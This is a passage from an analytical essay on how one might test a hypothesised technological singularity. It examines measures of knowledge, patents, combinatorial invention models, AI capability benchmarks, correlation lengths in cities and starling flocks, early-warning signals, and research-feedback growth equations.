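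### Could bits per operation measure knowledge?

Like operation counts, the number of bits a computer outputs is an unreliable measure of the knowledge it produces. In Shannon's theory, the message that is hardest to predict has the most bits, so random output has more than meaningful text of the same length. Random letters hold 4.7 bits each, while English prose holds roughly one bit per letter because readers can guess much of what comes next. If bits measured knowledge, a page of random letters would therefore contain several times as much knowledge as a page of English prose.

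Another definition takes the information in a text to be the length of the shortest program that could print it. Random text still scores highest, since the program has to contain the whole text. Calculation adds almost nothing to the score. A billion digits of π, for example, hold very little information because a short program can print them. A mathematical proof holds hardly more information than the statement of its theorem, because a short program could find the proof by trying every possible one in turn. That search might take longer than the age of the universe, but the definition ignores running time, which people save when somebody else has already found the proof.

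A more promising approach measures how much a result reduces uncertainty about a particular question. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 50 per cent, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether it will rain. A forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time reduces this to 0.47 bits, so it provides 0.53 bits of information. A random forecast correctly scores zero on this measure.

This measure works only for a chosen list of questions. A fixed list can't show a singularity because the information it can yield is limited. A thousand yes-or-no questions, for example, can yield at most a thousand bits. If people keep adding questions, the measure grows as fast as they add easy ones. It also doesn't measure importance. Learning whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, is true would provide at most one bit, as much as learning how a coin landed.

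Dividing by the number of operations does not solve these problems, and it turns a measure of quantity into a measure of efficiency. Suppose that information and computation follow power laws towards the same critical date, with exponents $\gamma_I$ and $\gamma_C$. Their ratio is then

$$\frac{I}{C} \propto (t_c - t)^{\gamma_C - \gamma_I}$$

If information and computation have equal exponents, the ratio of bits to operations stays constant up to the singularity. If computation has the larger exponent, the ratio falls to zero as information goes to infinity. A tester with a sound count of the information gained should therefore fit the curve to that count, and use the ratio only to estimate how far the number of operations has diverged from it.

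## Measuring technology

The phase-transition conjecture treats technology as an amount, so a second tractor adds to it even though it is not a new invention. Researchers can measure the amount of installed equipment, the number of inventions, or the performance of the best devices.

### The installed amount

The broadest measure of installed technology is its mass. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) estimates the mass of all solid objects that people have made and still use. It rose from about 35 billion tonnes in 1900 to about 1,100 billion in 2020, and overtook the dry mass of all living things in 2020, plus or minus six years. The next table compares it with world energy use (estimates from Our World in Data) and mobile phone subscriptions (figures from the International Telecommunication Union).

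| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | $1/g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made mass | 1900–2020 | 2.9% | 35 years |
| Human-made mass | around 2020 | 2.7% | 37 years |
| Energy use | 1900–1950 | 1.7% | 58 years |
| Energy use | 1950–2000 | 2.9% | 34 years |
| Energy use | 2000–2024 | 1.8% | 57 years |
| Phone subscriptions | 2000–2010 | 20% | 5 years |
| Phone subscriptions | 2010–2020 | 4.5% | 22 years |

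None of these growth rates has risen recently. In 2000, someone could have drawn a line through the first two values of $1/g$ for energy and predicted a singularity around 2047, but growth then slowed. Human-made mass grew fastest just after the Second World War, at over 5 per cent a year.

Mass, energy use and device counts all miss improvements in quality. Most of the mass of human-made objects is concrete, gravel and bricks. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 are equivalent to 20 million H100s, which would weigh 40,000 tonnes at two kilograms each. Humanity adds that much mass to its buildings, roads and machines in about forty seconds. Better technology can reduce energy use, as when an LED lamp replaces a bulb that used several times as much electricity. The count of any one device levels off once most people own one, and the number of devices falls when a smartphone replaces a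 camera, a radio and a map. Adding up different devices requires weighting them. Economists usually weight them by price, but the price of a computer of a given power falls as technology improves.

### Counting patents

A patent protects something new, so patent counts leave out copies and are closer to what the conjecture calls knowledge than to what it calls technology. They also depend on law and business strategy. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) reports that the United States has granted more than half of its patents since 1980. In 1982 Congress created a single appeals court for patent cases, which strengthened patent holders' position. *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) reports that semiconductor firms then built up large patent portfolios, partly to bargain with rivals who might sue them. Patenting can rise for this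 reason without any increase in invention.

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) tried to separate important patents from routine ones in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*. They compared the wording of each American patent since 1840 with that of earlier and later patents. A patent scores highly if it resembles later patents much more than earlier ones, which suggests it introduced something that others took up. They classed the top tenth as breakthroughs and calculated the number of breakthroughs per person each year.

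This index rises in waves. Electricity and transport drove it in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communication after 1980. These waves are hard to reconcile with smooth growth towards a critical date, although they could hide a slow underlying acceleration. The index also can't score the newest patents, because the later patents needed for comparison don't exist yet, so it leaves out the years that matter most for estimating a critical date.

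### How combining inventions could cause a singularity

Singularity researchers are also interested in patents because people may invent things by combining earlier inventions. If so, each new invention makes further combinations possible, which might accelerate growth enough for it to diverge.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that are one step away from what already exists the *adjacent possible*. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study an equation for it. Suppose that $M_t$ objects exist at step $t$, and that a fraction $\alpha$ of all possible combinations of two or more objects succeeds. Leaving out obsolescence,

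$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \alpha\sum_{i=2}^{M_t}\binom{M_t}{i} = M_t + \alpha\left(2^{M_t} - M_t - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and two objects at the start, the total goes from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and then about $10^{38}$. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, it barely changes for thousands of steps and then explodes around step 7,800.

The explosion happens because each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations. If the first addition takes a time $T$, the second takes at most $T/2$, the third at most $T/4$, and so on, so infinitely many additions fit within $2T$. The equation never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite number of objects, but a continuous-time version does. Cortês and colleagues treat the finite result as an artefact of using steps. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, argue that real systems are discrete and finite,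 so the infinity should be treated with caution. The disagreement matters little for testing, since the totals exceed anything physically possible within a few steps either way.

Bellina and colleagues also show that when $M$ grows continuously at a rate proportional to $2^M$, the number of objects rises logarithmically and only the *rate* of invention is hyperbolic. Each added object halves the time remaining before the singularity. A system with 10 objects and 100 years left has 11 objects with 50 years left, 12 with 25 years left and only about 25 with one day left. If inventors instead combine objects only in pairs, the total grows at a rate proportional to its square and is itself hyperbolic.

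A record of exponential growth does not rule out this kind of explosion. In one version of the equation, most new objects are modifications of single existing ones, and combinations are rare. The total grows by 1 per cent a step until about step 210, when combinations take over and it explodes. Cortês and colleagues note that there is almost no sign of the coming explosion during the exponential phase.

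#### Whether old inventions stay useful

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, add ageing to the model. Each invention combines $k$ earlier ones, and inventions become less useful as newer ones accumulate. If usefulness declines as a power of the number of newer inventions, with an exponent $a$ between 0 and 1, the feedback exponent is

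$$\varphi = k(1-a)$$

For pairs, $k = 2$. An ageing exponent of 0.25 gives $\varphi = 1.5$ and a singularity. An exponent of 0.5 gives exponential growth, and 0.75 gives slower-than-exponential growth.

If usefulness instead declines exponentially, inventors effectively draw on a fixed-size window of recent inventions. There is no singularity for any $k$, and growth eventually becomes linear. The early phase can still look hyperbolic. In an example that starts with 5,000 inventions, the hyperbola that approximates the early phase diverges after 250 years. The full model has only about 144,000 inventions at that point, and twenty years later growth has settled at nearly 200,000 a year. A hyperbola can therefore fit the early data well and still wrongly predict a singularity.

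The 2016 paper says that the model is not meant to reproduce the patent record. An earlier version, *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014), did fit a hyperbola to recent American patents. The best-fitting critical date was 2027, with $\gamma = 0.87$. The range of data used is unclear, because the fit covers the years after 1980 according to the text but after 1950 according to a figure caption.

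Patent counts after 2010 test the curve on data not used to fit it. The United States had issued about 7.86 million numbered patents by the end of that year. From that starting point, the curve predicts 13.6 million by June 2018 and about 39 million by June 2024. The actual total reached 10 million in June 2018 and 12 million in June 2024, growing at a steady 3 per cent a year. The curve also overestimates growth in yearly applications. It predicts that they would double between 2010 and 2019, but they rose by about a quarter.

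### Do combinations become building blocks?

Youn and colleagues tested the idea that inventions combine existing technologies, using the codes that American patent examiners assign to each invention's new features. There are about 161,000 codes, and 77 per cent of patents granted between 1790 and 2010 have at least two. The numbers of patents, codes and distinct combinations of codes all grew exponentially until about 1870. After that, the number of codes grew much more slowly, but combinations kept pace with patents, at about 0.6 new combinations per patent.

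Inventions therefore often combine technologies, but the supply of possible combinations does not seem to limit invention. The existing codes allow about 13 billion pairs, not counting larger sets, but the office has issued only about 12 million patents. If inventors already have far more combinations than they can try, adding more won't speed them up much. The number of inventors and the time each attempt takes would matter more.

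The explosion in Kauffman's equation also requires new combinations to become building blocks. Bellina and colleagues found that patents have grown exponentially since 1900, while the number of codes grew linearly until 1980. We would expect this if most combinations do not become building blocks. When $M$ grows linearly, the number of possible combinations, roughly $2^M$, grows exponentially and has no critical date. The evidence isn't conclusive, because examiners decide when to give a technology its own code, and a patented device can become a component of later ones without receiving a code.

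Sarica and Luo (2023), in *The Innovation Paradox*, extracted technical terms from the titles and abstracts of 5.8 million American patents instead of relying on examiners' categories. The running total of about 4 million terms grew linearly, as did the knowledge index that Kang and colleagues applied to patents. The digital records begin in 1976, so older terms count as new when they first reappear. Sarica and Luo start their trend in 1981 to reduce this problem, but any old terms that first reappear in the 1980s would still inflate growth in those years and could hide some later acceleration.

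There does seem to be some feedback between technologies. In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018) linked two fields if patents in one tended to precede patents in the other in the same region. They found a growing group of fields that support one another, but this doesn't show that $\varphi$ exceeds 1. Broad combinations may also matter less for breakthroughs than the models assume. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) cites a study by Kaplan and Vakili of 2,384 nanotechnology patents, in which the patents that opened new topics came more often from searching within one domain.

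### Performance records

Patent counts give a trivial improvement the same weight as the transistor. Performance measures avoid this by recording what a device can do, such as how many calculations it makes per second. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known search for faster-than-exponential growth in performance. It uses Koh and Magee's data on storage, communication and calculation, with one series for raw performance and one for performance per dollar in each category. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Each includes only technologies that set a record, from punch cards to optical disks and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

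Their main model for performance $y$ is

$$y = \left[1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\right]^{1/\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \beta y^{1-\lambda}$$

The feedback exponent is therefore $1 - \lambda$. Growth is exponential when $\lambda = 0$, and when $\lambda < 0$ it follows a power law that goes to infinity at a finite date. The model also allows errors in neighbouring years to be correlated, because treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

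In all six series, $\lambda$ was significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a single exponential. They then tried a double exponential and a curve made of two exponentials joined at a break. The two-part exponential had a better Bayesian information criterion than the power law in five series, and the power law had a better one than the double exponential in four. The differences were too small to choose between the three curves, and the singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful. The study is therefore good evidence of past acceleration but not of a singularity.

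Tracking a technology by its record performance can produce acceleration, much as adding two exponentials does. If mechanical calculators improve by 2 per cent a year and electronic computers, which start out worse, improve by 40 per cent, the record's growth rate jumps when computers overtake calculators. Meyer and Vallee (1975), whose work Sandberg describes, similarly found that technologies such as transport and typesetting had improved faster than exponentially overall, although individual devices followed S-shaped curves. Such a series of curves would approach a singularity only if faster and faster technologies kept arriving soon enough to sustain the trend.

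Later work mostly supports exponential improvement. A 2013 study of 62 technologies by Farmer, Trancik and others found that steady doubling predicted progress fairly well, according to the Santa Fe Institute. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) also concludes that individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates in the long run. Constant rates for individual technologies are compatible with the 2011 result if the acceleration came from switching between technologies.

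The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer, according to the TOP500 list, provides a more direct check on whether acceleration continued.

| Period | Growth per year | $1/g$ |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 – June 2008 | 1.9 times | 1.5 years |
| June 2008 – June 2018 | 1.6 times | 2.1 years |
| June 2018 – November 2024 | 1.5 times | 2.4 years |

$1/g$ has risen for about 25 years, so this record has been moving away from a singularity. But the list ranks machines by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, and AI supercomputers, which use lower precision, have improved faster.

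### AI capability on two scales

AI performance has no natural unit, unlike computing speed, which can be measured in calculations per second. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether the same progress looks linear or exponential. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen almost linearly since April 2024, by about 15 points a year, while METR's time horizon for largely the same models has grown exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series from 2019 and 89 days since 2024.

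The index combines scores from many benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. In the simplest version of such a model, the odds of success are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{k(C - D)}$$

Adding the same number to every $C$ and $D$ changes nothing, so the index is an interval scale and has no meaningful percentage growth rate. A gain of 15 points a year would appear as 12 per cent annual growth from GPT-4's score of 125.8 but only 9 per cent from GPT-6 Astra's score of 167.

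METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models. The time horizon $h$ is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success depend on the logarithm of task length $\tau$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{\tau}\right)^{b} = e^{b(\ln h - \ln \tau)}$$

The two equations have the same form, with $\ln h$ in place of $C$, so a straight line on Epoch AI's scale corresponds to an exponential on METR's. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the horizon went from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or almost six doublings. At about 4 points per doubling, a rise of 15 points a year implies a doubling time of about 99 days, close to METR's 89. The two measures give similar rates of improvement, and whether that improvement looks linear or exponential depends on the scale.

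A tester looking for a singularity should use the horizon itself, or the exponential of the index. Because the critical date is the same for any power of a quantity, the unknown constant $k$ doesn't affect it. The data available can still produce almost any answer:

- METR's table gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. A line through the two values of $1/g$ reaches zero at the start of 2028.
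- In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Lowering only the last of the three by that much moves the date to mid-2029.
- The index rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which gives a date in early 2029.
- Epoch AI's newer fit, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Compared with its earlier estimate of 15, this shows no acceleration and gives no date.

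The last comparison uses the most data. It suggests that progress sped up once, around 2024, and has been steady since.

METR's newest readings can't settle the question. In February 2026 it estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the March correction lowered to about 12. That spring it estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of those tasks are long enough. Suppose a test's twenty longest tasks each take people eight hours, and $b = 1$. A model with a 32-hour horizon should complete 16 of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon about 18. Chance alone changes the number by nearly two, so the test can hardly detect a doubling. METR appears to have published no horizon for GPT-6 Astra. Converting its index score at 4 points per doubling gives roughly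 64 hours, but nobody has checked whether the conversion holds at that length. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time.

Even with a perfect set of tasks, the horizon could become infinite without technology doing so. In a simple model that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025, an AI system has a constant chance per hour, $r$, of making a mistake that ruins the task, and its horizon is $\ln 2 / r$. If better training reduced $r$ linearly to zero, the horizon would grow hyperbolically and become infinite when $r$ reached zero. The system would then be completely reliable on this kind of task, but its speed and the number of copies in use, which is what the conjecture counts as technology, would still be finite.

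## Measuring interdependence between distant people

Interdependence is the remaining quantity that should diverge under the phase-transition conjecture. Its counterpart in physics is the correlation length, $\xi$. In a magnet, each atom directly affects only its neighbours, but those affect their own neighbours, so atoms far apart can vary together. For people, $\xi$ would be the distance over which changes in one city tend to accompany changes in others.

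### A correlation length for cities

A tester could estimate it as follows.

1. Choose something that many cities record often, such as monthly electricity use, and convert it to growth rates.
2. For every pair of cities, calculate the correlation $\rho$ between their growth rates over one year.
3. Sort the pairs by distance $r$ and average the correlations within each band of distances.
4. Fit $\rho(r) = e^{-r/\xi}$ to the averages. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope $-1/\xi$.
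5. Repeat for every year, and test the series of $\xi$ for a critical date like any other series.

Here is an invented example with two years of results:

| Distance between cities | Correlation in year 0 | Correlation in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 km | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 2,000 km | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 4,000 km | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Fitted $\xi$ | 1,000 km | 2,000 km |

If $\xi$ starts at 1,000 km, grows hyperbolically and doubles in the first twenty years, the critical date is year 40. By year 38, $\xi$ would be 20,000 km, which is half the Earth's circumference and the greatest distance that can separate two cities. A fit can still produce larger values, but they are unreliable. If $\xi$ were 100,000 km, cities on opposite sides of the Earth would have a correlation of 0.82, and an error of 0.05 in that correlation would move the estimate of $\xi$ to anywhere between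 76,000 and 142,000 km. A tester can therefore follow the curve only until $\xi$ has grown twentyfold.

Real data would be much noisier than the data in the table. With twelve monthly readings, a correlation of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.28. Averaging over many pairs reduces this error, but by less than it would if the pairs shared no cities. A longer window also reduces the error but blurs the changes in $\xi$ that the tester wants to see.

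The exponential is also a simplification. Close to a critical point, physicists use $\rho(r) \propto r^{-\eta}e^{-r/\xi}$, where $\eta$ is another exponent. As $\xi$ goes to infinity, the exponential factor approaches 1, leaving only $r^{-\eta}$. Distant cities would therefore still be less correlated than nearby ones at the critical date.

### Starlings over Rome

The method also works outside physics. In *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues (2009) reconstructed the position and velocity of individual starlings in 24 flocks above a roost in Rome. The flocks had 122 to 4,268 birds and were 9 to 86 metres long.

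Birds that all fly the same way have similar velocities whether or not they respond to one another. Cavagna and colleagues therefore subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's velocity. They measured the correlation at a given distance by multiplying the remainders for each pair of birds that far apart and averaging the products. Because the remainders add up to zero across the flock, the correlation must become negative at some distance. They took $\xi$ to be the distance at which it crosses zero, instead of fitting an exponential.

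In every flock, $\xi$ was close to 35 per cent of the flock's length. Earlier work had found that a starling responds directly to only about seven neighbours, so the correlations extended far beyond those neighbours. Physicists call such correlations *scale-free* because their range depends only on the size of the system.

Cavagna and colleagues tested the method by replacing the birds' velocities with random ones whose correlations faded over a length they chose. The measured $\xi$ rose with that length until the length exceeded the size of the flock, then levelled off, so the method cannot distinguish between correlation lengths larger than the flock. On the Earth, the zero crossing would level off at about 10,000 km, the value for a world divided into two opposite hemispheres. Cavagna and colleagues could also compare flocks of many sizes, but there is only one world, so the nearest substitute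 would be to repeat the analysis within countries and continents of different sizes.

A long correlation length doesn't necessarily mean that a system is near a critical point. Cavagna and colleagues thought criticality was the more likely explanation for the starlings, but they could not rule out that the birds simply imitate each other very precisely. *Colloquium* (2017), a review of criticality in living systems, notes that correlations in direction can span a flock without a critical point, though correlations in speed are harder to explain without one. *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021) argues that the flocks are too orderly to be near a critical point of the kind found in magnets. *Density-Independent Model of Self-Propelled Particles* (2013) questions whether the correlation length $\xi$ is really proportional to flock size. In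 its simulations, the ratio of $\xi$ to flock size falls slowly as the number of birds grows, which could look like exact proportionality in a small sample of flocks. Even if starling flocks are critical, they are so every evening without going through a transition.

### What social data offer

I know of no regular data series that measures the world's correlation length. The usual statistics measure flows across borders or how closely people and economies are connected.

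| Measure | Latest value | Limit | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade as a share of world output | about 20% (2025) | 100% | Just below its 2008 peak of 22% |
| DHL connectedness index | 25.8% (2025) | 100% | A record, but little changed since 2022 |
| KOF globalisation index, world average | 60.65 (2023) | 100 | Fell in the pandemic, then largely recovered |
| People between two Facebook users | 3.57 (2016) | 0 | Down from 3.74 in 2011 |

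The first two rows come from the *DHL Globalization Tracker* (Altman and Bastian, 2026). Its index compares international with domestic activity for 13 kinds of flow, on a scale from 0 per cent (nothing crosses a border) to 100 per cent (borders and distance have no effect). DHL funds the work and makes its money from international shipping, but the researchers are at New York University and publish their method.

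The index from KOF, a Swiss research institute, combines economic, social and political globalisation. The Swiss Times' *Switzerland the most globalized country according to the study* (2023) reports that the index was still below its pre-pandemic level in 2021, and KOF said the 2022 value was approaching that level. MEXC's *Philippines lands 72nd in globalization ranking* (2025) gives the 2023 figure. Macao News' *Globalisation slows as world openness dips* (2025) reports that a Chinese index of openness was 0.34 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2019.

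Trade's share of output has levelled off since 2008, and the broad indices have moved little in recent years, but some flows are still rising. DHL's *Globalization holds firm at a record level* (2026) reports that travel, student mobility and migration are at record highs. Information flows grew the most over the past two decades, but their growth has slowed since 2021.

The worldwide share of papers with authors in more than one country has fallen since 2020, but only because Chinese researchers publish many more papers with one another. Outside China the share is still rising. A tester who used the worldwide figure would record falling interdependence when the main change was that papers written entirely within China had become a larger part of the total.

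The average distance that traded goods travel seems closest to a correlation length, if only because it is a length. Using nine months of data, DHL put it at a record 5,010 km for 2025, but Altman and Bastian found a small decline with the full year's data. This measure also has a ceiling. Goods sent between random points on the globe would travel 10,000 km on average, so the distance could at most double.

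#### Direct contact and indirect influence

Trade statistics mostly record direct contact, like that between a starling and its seven neighbours, while a correlation length also includes influence that passes through others, so the two can change differently. China's share of American imports fell from 22 per cent in 2017 to 7 per cent in early 2026. But the United States also buys goods that other countries make with Chinese parts. With those parts included, China's share had fallen only slightly by 2024, the latest year with data, because much of the dependence had become indirect.

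Path lengths in social networks take such routes into account. Facebook's researchers counted the people on the shortest chain of friends between two users, and found an average of 3.74 in 2011 and 3.57 in 2016. That number can't fall much further. In a random network of $N$ people who each know $k$ others, the typical path has about $\ln N/\ln k$ steps. For eight billion people with 150 acquaintances each, that is 4.6 steps, and doubling everybody's acquaintances would only reduce it to 4.0. A short path also doesn't show that anything travels along it, and most people have no effect on a friend of a friend of a friend.

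### A measure with a ceiling can't diverge

Every measure in the table has a limit, so none can follow a power law to its critical date. The DHL index would reach 100 per cent after fewer than two more doublings. If it were growing hyperbolically towards a date forty years away, it would reach that limit about ten years before the date, and would have to leave the curve before then. A slowdown in such an index is therefore poor evidence that interdependence has stopped growing, just as a rise is poor evidence for a singularity.

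It is tempting to remove the ceiling with a formula. A correlation can't exceed 1, but $1/(1-\rho)$ goes to infinity as $\rho$ approaches 1. Suppose that the correlation between two economies rises by 0.01 a year:

| Year | $\rho$ | $1/(1-\rho)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 10 |

The last column is exactly $100/(50 - t)$, a hyperbola with a critical date in year 50. The singularity comes entirely from the formula, because the data follow a straight line.

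The correlation length has some of the same weakness. With only one pair of cities, $\xi = -r/\ln\rho$, which is close to $r/(1-\rho)$ when $\rho$ is near 1, so $\xi$ is just $\rho$ converted to a distance using $r$. It adds information only when it has to fit the correlations at many distances at once. A tester should therefore publish the correlation in each band of distances, and check that it falls with distance as the fit assumes, before interpreting a rise in $\xi$.

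Absolute flows, such as the volume of world trade, have no mathematical ceiling, but they can grow because economies get larger, even if those economies become no more dependent on one another. Trade growth is also easy to misread. Trade in goods grew by 2.7 per cent a year from 2016 to 2025 and by 5.3 per cent in 2025 alone, and a line through those two values of $1/g$ reaches zero around 2030, which would mean infinite growth. Altman and Bastian's composite forecast, however, is for growth to fall back to 3.6 per cent in 2027. They also report that goods used for AI accounted for about 76 per cent of the growth in goods trade in the first quarter of 2026, so the recent surge depends heavily on one investment boom.

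### Mutual influence and common shocks

In March 2020, stock markets around the world fell within days of one another as the pandemic spread. Their correlations jumped, but mostly because investors everywhere were reacting to the same news. Cavagna and colleagues describe a similar case in animals, where a whole group follows one leader. The animals move together, but a follower that changes direction has almost no effect on the rest.

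The cities show how badly a common shock can distort $\xi$. Suppose that influence between cities still fades over 1,000 km, but that a worldwide event now causes half of the variation in every city's growth rate. The correlation becomes

$$\rho(r) = 0.5 + 0.5\,e^{-r/1000}$$

with $r$ in kilometres. At the four distances in the first table this gives 0.80, 0.68, 0.57 and 0.51, and the best-fitting exponential on a logarithmic scale has a $\xi$ of about 4,900 km. The correlation length seems to have risen almost fivefold, although no city has gained any influence over another.

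A plot would show the mistake, because the correlations level off at 0.5 instead of falling towards zero. The tester could also subtract the world average from every city's growth rate, as Cavagna and colleagues did with the flock's velocity. That removes a shock that affects all cities equally, but it doesn't fully remove something like a rise in the oil price, which helps some cities and hurts others. Subtracting the average also removes any real influence that has spread to every city, which is what the conjecture predicts near the critical date.

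Local shocks are better evidence. If an earthquake closes a region's factories and output later falls in distant cities that buy their parts, the influence must have travelled from the region to those cities. Studying many such shocks would show whether their effects now spread further or faster than they used to. These shocks are too rare and too different in size for a yearly series, but they might allow a comparison between decades.

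National economies show the same problem. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2013 found that countries' growth rates moved together much more closely during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and less closely afterward. It attributed the increase more to common shocks than to stronger links between economies. Correlations measured only up to 2009 would have looked like an approach to a critical point.

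### Signs of a nearby transition

A tester might look for other signs of a transition instead of fitting a date. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed several that should appear in systems as different as lakes, financial markets and the climate. These signs are based on *critical slowing down*, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point.

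Let $y_n$ be the distance of some quantity from its normal level in period $n$. A fraction $\alpha$ of each deviation survives into the next period, and a new random shock of typical size $\sigma$ arrives:

$$y_{n+1} = \alpha y_n + \sigma\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is random noise with variance 1. If the variance $V$ is steady, it must satisfy $V = \alpha^2V + \sigma^2$, so

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\alpha^2}$$

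As recovery slows, $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a disturbance halves in one period and the variance is $1.3\sigma^2$. At $\alpha = 0.99$, a disturbance takes 69 periods to halve and the variance is about $50\sigma^2$. Successive readings also become more alike, and in systems with many connected parts, the parts usually become more correlated.

This formula has the same form as $1/(1-\rho)$, but here the tester measures the variance directly and so can observe a rise in it. The rise could still have another cause, such as larger shocks.

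#### False alarms

Some experiments support the idea. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years until its food web changed, using a neighbouring lake as a comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021), a laboratory system that can break into loud self-sustained oscillations produced no false warnings while its settings stayed constant.

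Outside controlled experiments, the signals are much less reliable. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) fitted two models to each of three data sets, with one model representing a stable system and the other a system approaching a crash. They then simulated 500 series from each model and checked how well rising variance distinguished the stable systems from those approaching a crash.

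| Data | Crashes detected, allowing 5% false alarms | False alarms, if 90% of crashes are to be detected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 5.0% | 81% |
| Climate before the end of a glacial period | 5.4% | 93% |

In the last two cases variance was almost useless. A test that compared the two models directly did better, detecting 61, 34 and 100 per cent of crashes with 5 per cent false alarms. But the setting favoured this test, because the simulated series came from the same models that it compared.

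Looking back at famous collapses makes early warning signals seem better than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that when researchers select systems because they shifted suddenly, the records often contain rising variance, even if the shifts happened by chance and nothing had brought the systems closer to a tipping point. In their review *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) also point out that not all sudden shifts come with slowing down.

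Later field studies have been discouraging. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, identifies shallow lakes as the ecosystems where theory gives most reason to expect the signals. Yet O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, found the signals of limited use in real lakes. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied honeybee colonies. Their colony models have a critical point, and they found the expected trends in real hive temperatures, but the trends did little to separate colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better but still modest guide.

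These error rates matter for a singularity test because there is only one civilisation, with nothing to serve as a control in the way a neighbouring lake can. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a transition is near, and then sees variance rise. That chance rises to 36 per cent with the error rates from the simulated population (25 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms), but only to 11 per cent with those from the climate record.

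Civilisation's output and knowledge also grow, so they have no normal level to return to. A tester first has to subtract a trend, and a poorly chosen trend leaves slow deviations that look just like slow recovery. Even a correct warning wouldn't show which transition is coming. If stock prices began to fluctuate more widely and recover more slowly, a financial crash would be a far more obvious explanation than a singularity.

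## Measuring the feedback instead of the curve

Fitted dates and warning signals both look for the effects of an approaching singularity. A tester can instead measure its supposed cause, by asking whether more knowledge speeds up the making of knowledge enough for growth to diverge. Economists often describe that process with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cR^{\lambda}A^{\varphi}$$

where $A$ is the stock of ideas, $R$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work: at $\lambda = 0.5$, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas a year. The exponent $\varphi$ has a narrower meaning here than in the simple growth law, because it covers only the effect of existing ideas when research effort stays the same. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if earlier researchers have used up the easy discoveries.

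### When the equation diverges

With $R$ fixed, the equation reduces to the simple growth law, and $A$ diverges only if $\varphi$ exceeds 1.

Now suppose that $\varphi$ is below 1 but society keeps adding researchers, so that $R$ grows at a constant rate $g_R$. The growth rate of ideas is $g_A = cR^{\lambda}A^{\varphi-1}$, which stays constant only if $\lambda g_R = (1-\varphi)g_A$. Ideas therefore settle into exponential growth with

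$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi} = r$$

Economists call $r$ the return to research. If $r = 2$ and research effort grows at 3 per cent a year, ideas grow at 6 per cent a year with no critical date.

The outcome changes if ideas themselves supply the research effort, as when better software does some of the research. If $R$ is proportional to $A^{\beta}$, then $dA/dt$ is proportional to $A^{\varphi+\lambda\beta}$. The total feedback exponent is $\varphi + \lambda\beta$, and for $\varphi$ below 1 it exceeds 1 exactly when

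$$r\beta > 1$$

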